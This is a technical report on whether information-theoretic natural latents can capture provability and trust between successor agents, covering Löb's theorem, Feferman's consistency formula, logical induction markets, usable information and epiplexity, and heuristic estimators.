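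Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, found a less obvious example. He kept the ordinary rules of inference and changed only the formula that identifies the axioms. In his version, a sentence counts as an axiom if it is an axiom of PA and is consistent with the axioms listed before it. PA proves that each finite part of itself is consistent, so it can prove that each particular axiom qualifies, and the formula picks out exactly the axioms of PA.

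With this definition, PA proves its own consistency, because it can carry out the following argument. A proof uses finitely many axioms, so in any proof of 0 = 1, one of the axioms used would come latest in the list. That axiom qualifies only if no contradiction follows from it and the ones before it, but the proof would derive a contradiction from just those axioms.

For both formulas, PA therefore proves the soundness instance for 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1, which Löb's theorem would rule out if it applied. The theorem's proof fails for Mostowski's formula because the formula lacks distribution. It excludes proofs of 0 = 1 but not proofs of 2 + 2 = 5, although a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 leads directly to a proof of 0 = 1. The theorem's proof also fails for Feferman's formula, which has necessitation and distribution but lacks positive introspection. However, the 2020 survey also describes a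 formula without positive introspection for which PA still cannot prove consistency.

If we repeat the first example with each formula in place of □, and leave the consistency of PA in the usual sense uncertain, we get three different results:

| Formula for provability | Instance for 0 = 1 | Instance for 2 + 2 = 5 | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Undecided | Undecided | Consistency of PA |
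| Mostowski's | Theorem | Undecided | Constant |
| Feferman's | Theorem | Theorem | Constant |

The three formulas are true of the same sentences, but the natural latent changes from one row to the next. The joint distribution therefore reflects the difference between the formulas, because a coherent distribution gives every theorem probability 1. Someone has to work out by logic which soundness instances are theorems before the natural latent conditions apply.

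Mostowski's formula is easy to program, but it doesn't let an agent avoid the Löbian obstacle. A successor that uses it throws away any proof that ends in 0 = 1, and its parent can prove that it never acts on one. But the successor might still act on a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, and the parent can rule that out only by proving that PA is consistent.

Feferman's formula is harder to program, because no finite search can establish that a list of axioms will never lead to a contradiction. The successor could instead search for a PA-proof that the list is consistent. But then an axiom is accepted when a certain computation halts, and Feferman's paper also shows that consistency is unprovable when the axioms are defined in that way. The same applies to any program that recognises PA's axioms by a computation and uses the ordinary rules of inference.

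His formula also would not justify trust in every proof. The knower paradox requires only necessitation and a self-referential sentence, so PA cannot prove all the soundness instances for his formula unless PA is inconsistent.

Kreisel considered such formulas unnatural, and for years he pressed Feferman to explain which presentations of a theory are the proper ones. In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman grants that Kreisel had a point and describes his attempts, from 1980 on, to answer him. For an agent, a reasonable standard is that the right formula describes what the successor's code does. But that standard concerns what a formula means, and a joint distribution cannot supply it.

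### Would more variables restore the meaning?

A defender of the information-theoretic approach could reply that two variables are too few, because any pair of yes-or-no questions might have the same probabilities as two events on a die. If we included every sentence of arithmetic, the pattern of dependence among them might be so intricate that only statements about provability could fit it.

Adding variables does not have this effect. Suppose we list all the sentences again and toss a coin for each one. Each coin's bias is the probability of its sentence, given the truth-values that the earlier tosses assigned to the earlier sentences. The sequence of heads and tails then has exactly the same joint distribution as the truth-values, however intricate that distribution is.

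A standard theorem of algebra leads to a stronger result. We can split any statement that PA does not refute into two smaller possibilities by adding either some further undecided sentence or its negation. If we treat provably equivalent sentences as one, we can pair up the sentences of any two consistent theories that have this property and a countable language, in a way that preserves "and", "or" and "not". PA and PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" are two such theories. Every coherent distribution over sentences that accepts the first theory therefore has a counterpart that accepts the second, with the same joint probabilities. From the probabilities alone, without the names of the sentences, we could not tell a reasoner who accepts PA from one who also believes that PA is inconsistent.

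The defender could insist on keeping the variables' names, so that we know which variable stands for P and which for □P. The distribution would then contain a good deal of information about provability. If it gives every undecided sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the theorems are exactly the sentences with probability 1. Löb's theorem then means that if □P → P has probability 1, so does P.

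But this rule needs a map from each sentence P to the sentence □P, and neither mediation nor redundancy includes one. Adding the text of each sentence to the observables would not provide it. The text is a constant to a reasoner who already knows it, so it changes no entropy, and to any other reasoner it is just another variable whose values we can rename without changing any entropy. A theory of abstraction could add the map, but it would have to take the map's properties from logic, including the three that Löb's proof requires.

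## Can the conditions be applied to a reasoner that is unsure about mathematics?

Dana knows that two programs compute the same digit of pi, but she has run neither. No coherent distribution that accepts PA can represent her uncertainty about the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction for reasoners like her. If we can compute entropies from the probabilities it produces, the natural latent conditions will apply to mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet.

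### A market in sentences

A hypothetical market sells shares in mathematical sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70%. Meanwhile a slow theorem-prover publishes its results. By day n, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

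Traders place orders based on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem-prover publishes a proof, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day after risking only a limited sum. These prices therefore do not form a logical inductor.

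A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10, since A or B must be true. To count such gains, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth-values that follows simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when someone proved the sentence, prices would estimate provability instead of truth.

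A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy a sentence whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it whenever it wasn't, so he would trade at every price. If his orders are continuous, a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact, in the form of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, to construct a logical inductor. Their program combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

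### What the prices must do

Several properties follow from the criterion, because any market without them would give some efficient trader an endless source of profit.

The price of each sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices also form a coherent distribution, so theorems end up at $1 and their negations at $0.

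A reasoner could achieve that much by waiting for proofs. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program lists one theorem per day, and the proofs take far longer to find than the theorems take to write down, the price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy started trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

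The same kind of learning applies to relationships between sentences. Suppose there is a fixed number of sequences of sentences, and PA proves for every n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true. The prices of the nth sentences on day n then add up to $1, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. This holds even if nobody can yet tell which sentence is true. If the total stayed at $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each sentence, wait until it was clear that he would owe only $1, and keep 5 cents.

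When the truth of the sentences in a sequence looks random, the inductor learns how often they are true. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if a proportion p of its sentences is true and no efficient method of selecting among them, even one that uses the market's prices, finds a different proportion. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. Garrabrant and colleagues' example is the claim that a certain decimal digit of pi is a 7. The Ackermann function gives the digit's position, and it grows so fast that computing the digits by the day they are needed is hopeless. If there is no shortcut for predicting these digits, which nobody has proved, the price approaches 10 cents.

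The criterion also explains why the limiting price of an undecided sentence is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share when it dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. He would spend at most $1 and collect an unlimited number of shares, all of which might still pay out.

These guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on finitely many days, so it could price every sentence at zero on day 23. No general method can calculate how long an inductor will take to reach good prices.

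### Computing entropies from prices

The prices on any particular day may not form a probability distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent on the same day. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200% given B.

The following original extension applies the natural latent conditions to prices by using combinations of sentences. Let the observables X₁ and X₂ and the latent L each be the truth-value of a sentence, and suppose an efficiently listed sequence gives one such triple for each day.

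1. Three sentences have eight possible combinations of truth-values. Each combination is itself a sentence, such as "X₁ and X₂ and not L", and has a price.
2. Exactly one of the eight is true, by logic alone, so their prices on day n add up to nearly $1.
3. Divide each price by the total. The results are never negative and add up to exactly 1, so they form an ordinary joint distribution over X₁, X₂ and L.
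4. Entropies computed from this distribution obey the chain rule, symmetry and non-negativity. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable therefore holds for them exactly.
5. The market also has a separate price for X₁ by itself. Four of the eight combinations make X₁ true, and the difference between their total price and the price of X₁ shrinks to zero. Otherwise a trader could buy whichever was cheaper and sell the other.

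For a fixed number of sentences, entropy changes continuously with the probabilities. The theorem therefore also holds for the market's own prices, with an error that vanishes as n grows. At finite n, the error can be significant. If one percentage point of probability is on the wrong combinations, the entropy of the eight combinations can be off by up to 0.11 bits.

The extension also works for a latent with more than two values, if a few sentences can describe it. It is less useful for a case like Carol's two batches of 1,000 coin flips, which would need prices for 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The guarantee covers any fixed number of sentences, but the errors in so many prices might not become small for an enormously long time.

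### The digit of pi as a dated latent

To apply this to Dana's programs, we need a sequence of digits instead of a single digit. Let Xₙ be the sentence "program A prints 'even' for the nth position" and Yₙ the same sentence about program B, where the positions again grow like the Ackermann function. Both programs compute base-16 digits of pi, so PA refutes "Xₙ and not Yₙ" and "Yₙ and not Xₙ" for every n. The prices of these two combinations on day n approach zero. If the parities are pseudorandom with frequency one half, the prices of "both even" and "both odd" each approach 50 cents.

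The inductor therefore arrives at Dana's probabilities. The two outputs share one bit, and the parity of the digit is a natural latent with errors that approach zero. This explains why Dana should hold these probabilities, which the theory of natural latents left open. Any market that kept pricing the outputs differently would lose money to efficient traders without limit.

The next table shows how the prices for one even digit might develop. The first row is only a possibility, because no theorem determines the prices that early.

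| Stage | Both even | Both odd | Outputs differ | Shared information | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductor has not connected the programs | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 bits | A constant |
| Connected, but digit unknown | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit | Parity of the digit |
| Digit computed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | A constant |

The latent appears when the inductor learns how the programs are related and disappears when it learns the answer. Both changes come from thinking, without any new observation. So whether a latent over mathematical facts is natural has to be specified relative to a stage of reasoning.

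Ordinary latents can also stop being informative. Someone who measures the temperature of a gas precisely is no longer uncertain about it, but another person can still treat it as a latent. With pi, however, everyone who thinks for long enough reaches the last row. If Alice has reached it and Bob has not, they no longer agree about the observables, so the translation theorem does not apply.

### When would two inductors agree?

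Suppose Alice and Bob are both logical inductors over PA. The translation theorem requires them to give the observables the same probabilities, and whether they do depends on what kind of sentences the observables are.

For an efficiently listed sequence of theorems, Alice and Bob come to agree because both their prices on day n approach $1. But they are then nearly certain of the observables, so only nearly constant latents can be redundant. On pseudorandom sequences, they agree while still being uncertain, which makes informative latents possible. However, the sequence must be pseudorandom for both of them. The definition of pseudorandomness allows the method that picks out sentences to use the inductor's own prices. If Alice's theorem-prover were fast enough to compute the digits in advance, her prices would reveal them, and the sequence would be predictable for her, though it could still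 be pseudorandom for Bob.

In the limit, Alice and Bob also agree about every sentence that PA proves or refutes, and such sentences have no entropy. They may disagree for a long time first.

They need not agree about undecided sentences, even in the limit. The following argument is original. Suppose the language contains infinitely many yes-or-no symbols, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, that no axiom mentions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of "the first n symbols alternate between true and false" stays above some fixed positive amount, however large n is. Suppose this amount is 1 cent for Alice. There are 252 patterns of ten symbols in which exactly five are true, and their limiting prices add up to at most $1. At least one of these patterns therefore has a limiting price of at most about 0.4 cents.

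Bob can now copy Alice's prices but swap the names of the symbols, so that he gives the alternating pattern the price Alice gives this cheaper one. Since no axiom mentions the symbols, his prices also form a logical inductor over the same theory. Any trader who exploited him could exploit Alice by making the same trades with the names swapped. Yet Alice's limiting price for the alternating pattern is at least 1 cent, and Bob's is at most 0.4 cents.

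Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting price of an undecided sentence of arithmetic, such as the consistency of PA, must lie between C × 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − C × 2⁻ᵏ, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a positive constant. These bounds leave a wide range of possible values, and none of the paper's theorems requires two inductors to converge to the same one.

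A latent can sometimes remain natural despite this disagreement. Whatever the probability that PA is consistent, its consistency is an exact natural latent over the soundness instances for 0 = 1 and 2 + 2 = 5, so in the limit it is a natural latent for every inductor over PA. But this is a special case that follows from the proof that the sentences are equivalent. The translation theorem does not guarantee a shared latent for Alice and Bob here, because their probabilities may differ.

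No one appears to have published an attempt to combine logical induction with natural latents. *Math for AI safety*, a survey from September 2026, presents logical induction as a way for an agent to estimate what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available, and natural latents as a first answer to whether two models that predict alike must share concepts. It does not connect the two in those discussions.

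### Why a Bayesian trusts its later credence

Logical induction also has a theorem about self-trust, which is easier to understand by comparison with an ordinary Bayesian. Suppose a detective is waiting for a laboratory result about Miss Scarlet, a murder suspect.

| Result | Probability of result | Later credence that Scarlet is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Weak match | 0.3 | 0.80 |
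| No match | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The detective's credence today must be the weighted average of these later credences, 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.48. If someone who has seen the result tells her only that her later credence will be above 0.7, the result must be a strong or a weak match, so her credence becomes (0.19 + 0.24)/0.5 = 0.86.

This kind of trust is automatic for any Bayesian. Let A be a claim, let e range over the possible pieces of evidence, and let Q be the later credence, so that Q = P(A|e) once e is known. By the law of total expectation, the probability that A is true and Q is above p is the sum of P(e) × P(A|e) over all the evidence that would raise Q above p. Each P(A|e) in this sum is greater than p. The sum is therefore greater than p × P(Q > p), provided that Q has some chance of being above p. Dividing by P(Q > p) gives

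P(A | Q > p) > p.

The detective can trust her later self without an extra axiom that it is reliable, as long as she obeys the probability axioms, knows what evidence might arrive, and knows that she will update on it correctly. Because she is logically omniscient, she has already worked out what each piece of evidence would imply.

### A sentence about its own future price

A logical inductor changes its prices through further computation as well as when it receives theorems, so the argument above does not apply to it directly. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the property they want with soundness. A natural counterpart to soundness replaces proof with high confidence. If the inductor learns that its later price for a sentence will be above p, it should give that sentence a probability of at least about p now.

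This requirement is too strong, as a self-referential sentence shows. We can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence χ equivalent to "on a certain later day, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learns that the price will be above 50 cents, it can conclude that χ is false. It should then give χ a probability of about zero today, even though its later self will give χ more than 50%, so it is right to distrust the later price.

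The detective does not have this problem because the murder does not depend on her credence. If χ were a claim about her exact later credence, the evidence would settle it, so her later credence in it would have to be 0 or 1. But the claim would be true if that credence were 0 and false if it were 1, so she could not update correctly.

An inductor gives sentences like χ a price that approaches 50 cents as the days go by. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain-scanner and asks how likely you are to assign this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, you should expect the claim to be true, so your credence rises above 80%, and if you become confident that you won't, your credence falls. Your credence is stable only if it stays so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will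 find it on.

Their self-trust theorem, Theorem 4.12.4 in the 2016 paper, therefore softens the threshold. Instead of asking whether the later price is above p, it uses a weight w that increases gradually. The weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, and 1 if it is at least p + δ, where δ is a small positive number. In between, the weight is (later price − p)/δ. Let 1(φ) be 1 if the sentence φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. For any efficiently listed sequence of sentences,

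Eₙ[1(φ) × w] ≥ p × Eₙ[w], up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

If w could only be 0 or 1, this would be the detective's inequality before dividing by P(Q > p).

A numerical example shows how the softer threshold handles χ. Suppose the later price will be within a thousandth of a cent of 50 cents, either above or below, and let δ be half a cent. If p is 49 cents, the weight is 1 in either case and so carries no information about whether χ is true. The left side of the inequality is therefore about 0.5, and the right side is 0.49. If p is exactly 50 cents, χ is false whenever the weight is above zero, so the left side is zero. The weight is at most 0.002, so the right side is also close to zero, and the inequality holds within its permitted error.

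The inequality is weighted by the probability the inductor assigns to the later price exceeding p. If that probability is very low, both sides are close to zero, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about what the inductor would believe if the price did exceed p.

### Where the trust comes from

An inductor that lacked this trust would lose money to a trade that exploited the mispricing. To illustrate with my own numbers, let p be 90 cents, and suppose the inductor today values an asset that pays 1(φ) × w at 30 cents and an asset that pays w at 40 cents. By the self-trust theorem, the first price should be at least 0.9 × 40, or 36 cents.

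A trader buys one unit of the first asset for 30 cents and sells 0.9 units of the second for 36 cents, which leaves him 6 cents. On the later day he sells w shares of φ. If w is above 0, he receives more than 90 cents for each share, which covers the 90w cents he owes on the second asset. If w is 0, he sells nothing and owes nothing. The shares he sold cancel the first asset, so he keeps at least 6 cents whether or not φ is true. If such prices occurred again and again, his profits would grow without limit.

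The trade also explains why the threshold is softened. The trader has to sell w shares, and his orders must change continuously with the price, so the weight w cannot jump from 0 to 1 at exactly 90 cents.

Nothing in this argument uses entropy, mediation or redundancy, and an example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows that such conditions could not replace it. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of one half today and is certain that its later self will discover whether φ is true, then give φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is still one half, the same as today's. But the reasoner plainly should not trust its later self, and the self-trust theorem rules this case out, because with p at 0.9 the left side of the inequality would be 0 and the right side would be 0.45.

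The next comparison is original to this report. Take the truth of φ as one observable and the later probability as the other. In the insane case, they share one bit, and the truth of φ is an exact natural latent over them. The same holds if the later self is sane and gives φ probability 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. The entropies, mediation errors and redundancy errors are identical because the two cases differ only in which later probability goes with which truth-value. An agent that checked only these conditions would therefore approve both later selves or neither.

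The trust that inductors do have is still weaker than soundness. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if PA is consistent, an inductor over PA learns to expect no contradiction from any proof search whose length is given by a computable function f, however fast f grows. Its price on day n for "PA has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. But its price for the general claim that PA is consistent settles below $1, and so does its price for □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

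## Does it help to count only the information a limited reasoner can use?

Shannon's measures don't account for how long it takes to compute one thing from another. By these measures, a spy who intercepts encrypted messages has a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because he could decrypt the messages with unlimited computing time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to argue that a measure of information should depend on what the observer can compute. Such a measure might also suit an agent that can't yet work out what its successor will prove.

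### Two measures for limited observers

Xu and colleagues start with a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Each rule f takes in some side information x, or nothing, and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

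In this formula, f[x](y) is the probability that the rule gives to the actual value y after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who sees nothing. The predictive V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family must also allow the observer to ignore side information, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the definitions reduce to Shannon's.

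For example, suppose X is a pair of fair coin tosses and Y is whether they match. By Shannon's measure, X gives 1 bit about Y. An observer limited to rules that use only one of the coins gets no usable information about Y, because one coin alone doesn't show whether the two match. If a helper looks at both coins and writes "match" or "no match" on a card, the card gives the observer 1 usable bit. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, processing data can never increase the information it carries about something else. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable, not as creating information.

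Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also count the length of the prediction rule. They consider programs that can calculate the probability of any given data, and produce random samples, within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P that minimises its own length plus the average surprise, |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. The length of P is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can learn from the data. The average surprise is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data looks to that observer. Some generators turn a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed, but its time-bounded entropy is nearly the length of the whole string, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

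To test the distinction, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. The models quickly learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as they received more computing power. All three rules are equally short and deterministic, so an observer with unlimited computing power could predict their results with certainty. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) has since applied the measure to markets, and notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's source code.

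### A function that is hard to reverse

A one-way permutation is a function f that pairs each n-bit input with a different n-bit output, is fast to compute, and is impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography assumes that something like them does. A toy version raises 2 to the power x and keeps the remainder after division by 11. It maps 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 8 and 4 to 5, and as x runs from 1 to 10, each number from 1 to 10 appears exactly once as an output. With a suitable prime of several hundred digits in place of 11, the function is still quick to compute, but there is no publicly known way to reverse it quickly on an ordinary computer.

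Let the observables be a random n-bit input X₁ and the output X₂ = f(X₁). By Shannon's measure, H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁) are both zero, so the input and the output are each an exact natural latent over the pair. In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, the two are the same latent with different labels.

A limited reasoner can compute the output from the input but cannot recover the input from the output, so for this reasoner the input is not redundant. Finzi and colleagues prove that the input's time-bounded entropy given the output eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. Their proof uses a predictor to guess the input from the output, by drawing one sample from the predictor's distribution over inputs. The guess's chance of success is the average probability that the predictor gives to the true input. If no fast method succeeds more than one time in a million, the predictor must have at least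 log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, bits of uncertainty.

The output, by contrast, is still a natural latent for the limited reasoner, who can easily read it off either observable. Once the reasoner knows the output, neither observable provides any more usable information about the other. The bounded measure therefore distinguishes a latent that Alice could translate in practice from one that she could translate only in principle.

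This result depends on requiring programs to produce samples. A rule that only had to score proposed inputs could compute f for each one, then give probability 1 to the input whose result matches the output and 0 to the rest. Its average surprise would be zero, even though it could not find the input.

### Which steps of the core theorem survive?

According to the core theorem, a variable M that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines every variable R that is redundant over them. To restate this for a limited reasoner, we need a measure of what one variable adds to another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information as what Z provides about Y beyond a variable W, which we can write as I_V(Z→Y|W) = H_V(Y|W) − H_V(Y|W,Z). The rest of this subsection is an original derivation, in which we take V to be the rules that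 can both score and sample within some time limit and go back through the six steps of the proof.

| Step | What it uses | For a limited reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition of information | Holds |
| 2 | Extra knowledge never hurts | Holds if rules may ignore any input |
| 3 | Symmetry | Fails |
| 4 and 5 | Chain rule for information about X₁ | Hold |
| 6 | Symmetry, then the definition | Fails as written, but can be repaired |

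Steps 4 and 5 still hold because both concern uncertainty about a single target, X₁. The information that R and X₂ together provide about X₁ is the drop in uncertainty when the reasoner learns R, plus the further drop when it learns X₂. However, the chain rule for joint uncertainty fails. For a one-way permutation, the total uncertainty is about n bits when the reasoner predicts the input and then the output, but it is higher in the reverse order. Wentworth and Lorell's proof relies on that rule to split the error of a diagram into one term for each variable.

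In step 6, the theorem requires that R add little to what M and X₂ already reveal about X₁. R adds nothing if the reasoner has time to compute it from X₂ and then use it.

Step 3 can't be repaired this way, because without symmetry the theorem can be false. Suppose two officials choose their own cryptographic keys at random and sign the same random 2,000-bit message R. In the simplest form of the RSA signature scheme, anyone can recover the message from a signature using the signer's public key, but only the signer can produce the signature. R is therefore redundant over the two signatures. Let M be a constant. Seeing one official's signature doesn't help anyone forge the other's, since a forger could have made up his own key and signed the message with it.

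If forgers succeed at most one time in a million, someone who has seen the second signature still has at least 20 bits of uncertainty about the first. The second signature therefore provides at most 1,980 usable bits about the first, and vice versa, so the constant's mediation error is at most 1,980 bits. Its redundancy errors are practically zero, so the theorem would require the constant to leave at most about 1,980 bits of uncertainty about the message. In fact it leaves all 2,000. The gap is far larger if no forger does much better than guessing, because the constant then almost mediates, even though each signature reveals the whole message.

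A repaired theorem needs an assumption about what the mediator lets the reasoner do. One that works is that Bob can use the value of M to generate random examples of X₁ quickly and with the right probabilities. Suppose that M mediates exactly in Shannon's sense and that Alice's R is an exact function of each observable. The original theorem then guarantees that every X₁ possible given M yields the same R, so Bob can obtain R by generating one example and applying Alice's function to it. For instance, if Alice's latent is temperature, Bob can simulate a chunk of gas using his own concepts and put a simulated thermometer in it. This takes as long as one simulation and one reading. The method also tolerates some error. If R is still a function of X₁ but M leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about R, Bob's answer is right at least 93% of the time.

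### What a fixed class of predictors leaves out

Dana does not know whether the base-16 digit of pi at position 10²⁴ is even or odd, but the V-entropy of the digit's parity is zero, not the 1 bit one might expect. V-entropy is defined using the best rule in a family, and any reasonable family contains the rules "certainly even" and "certainly odd". One of them is correct, so the V-entropy is zero even though Dana has no way of knowing which one it is.

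Finzi and colleagues partly avoid this by counting the length of the program. If no short program can compute a block of a million bits of pi in the time allowed, a program must either contain the block or treat it as random, and the total is about a million bits either way. But writing a single digit into the program adds about one bit, which is less than the arbitrary differences in program length between programming languages. The same is true of the single soundness instance an agent needs before it acts.

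Like Shannon's measures, V-information can't distinguish the sane later self from the insane one in the discussion of logical induction, because a prediction rule can reverse the insane self's verdicts. A reasoner would need to know how the verdicts relate to the truth before it knew to reverse them, but V-information is calculated as if the reasoner already knew this. Measures like V-information account for limits on computation, but a fixed class of predictors does not by itself describe a reasoner that judges its own outputs.

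### Estimates that presume independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The quantities it estimates can include its own outputs. Unlike a proof-checker, it always gives an answer, and later arguments can change that answer.

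Their main example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Among numbers around 485 million, about 1 in 20 is prime. If we know nothing about how the primality of x relates to that of x + 2, we can presume the two are independent and estimate that both are prime for 1 value of x in 400. We may then notice that x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. About 1 odd number in 10 is prime, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring it to about 1 in 300. For x and x + 1, the presumption also gives 1 in 400 at first, but one of the two is always even, so the true frequency is zero.

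The correction for odd and even numbers uses mediation. Christiano and colleagues quote the mathematician Terence Tao's advice that, when events have an obvious correlation and we suspect no others, we should treat them as independent given its cause. Here the cause is whether x is odd. In the theory of natural latents, however, the distribution is given, so we can check whether mediation holds. The estimator has no distribution to check, so it assumes independence to produce an estimate and drops the assumption if someone finds a reason to.

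The presumption also has no counterpart to redundancy. Learning that x is not prime doesn't reveal whether x is odd, so the parity of x, which is the mediator here, is not a natural latent over the two facts about primality. Two estimators are not guaranteed to use the same variables to account for a correlation.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties of a good estimator. It should estimate constants correctly, estimate the sum of two quantities as the sum of their estimates, and respect proofs. It should also ignore irrelevant arguments, be unaffected by the order or repetition of arguments, and presume independence when it has no reason not to. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, follows averages and selected correlations through a calculation, but it can give a negative estimate for the average of a squared real number.

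### Can an estimator trust itself?

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues ask what it would mean for an estimator to trust itself. If a self-trusting estimator received an argument showing only that some other argument would raise its estimate of a quantity, it would raise the estimate at once, without seeing the other argument. They suggest that Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, because the estimator treats the existence of an argument as a reason that later evidence can defeat. It need not give a high probability to the implication "if such an argument exists, the conclusion is true".

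Christiano and colleagues add that such an estimator might come to believe that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. ZFC proves that every finite set of its axioms has a proof of consistency in ZFC. An estimator that treated the mere existence of these proofs as strong evidence could conclude that each finite set is almost surely consistent, and therefore that ZFC is too. Weaver's machine could not take the corresponding step from "each case is provable" to "every case is true". Christiano and colleagues call this part of the appendix speculative and advise most readers to skip it. They also say that investigating such a rule properly would require a clearer idea of how an estimator would work.

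Löb's theorem may still cause trouble, as the following original argument shows. Let S be the sentence "some argument raises the estimate for P above 90%". Suppose the estimator accepts proofs in a theory T, and a proof of S is enough to raise its estimate for P above 90%.

1. If T proves S, that proof is itself an argument that raises the estimate above 90%, so S is true.
2. T can verify this from the estimator's code, so T proves □S → S.
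3. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

The argument works for any P, so the estimator would find a persuasive argument for every statement, including false ones. FairBot cooperates with its copy for much the same reason. A disproof of P could bring the estimate back down, but many false statements have no disproof in T.

A discount would break the loop, because a proof of S that raised the estimate only to 89% would no longer make S true. But trust would then weaken with each layer of arguments about arguments, much as κ falls by one with each successor in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second construction.

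### Work since 2022

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, a reasonable estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Before seeing the proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90 on average, just as the detective's credence equals the average of her possible later credences.

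This condition concerns the estimator's estimates of its own outputs, but it is hard to use as a test. An estimator could satisfy it just by treating questions about itself as a special case, and an estimator complicated enough to be useful may be hard to reason about. The 2024 paper therefore also considers whether errors average out over a known distribution of problems. Even this criterion can be intractable to meet. For products of random variables with a joint normal distribution, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

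The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this work began, has since concentrated on neural networks. Its overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, treats how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team moved on to simple networks with random weights and to a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method based on reasoning from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

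*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) confirms this for wide networks of a simple type with random weights, where a form of cumulant propagation estimates the expected loss more efficiently than sampling does. The paper conjectures that structural methods can match any estimation procedure if they also have access to the process that trained or selected the network's weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

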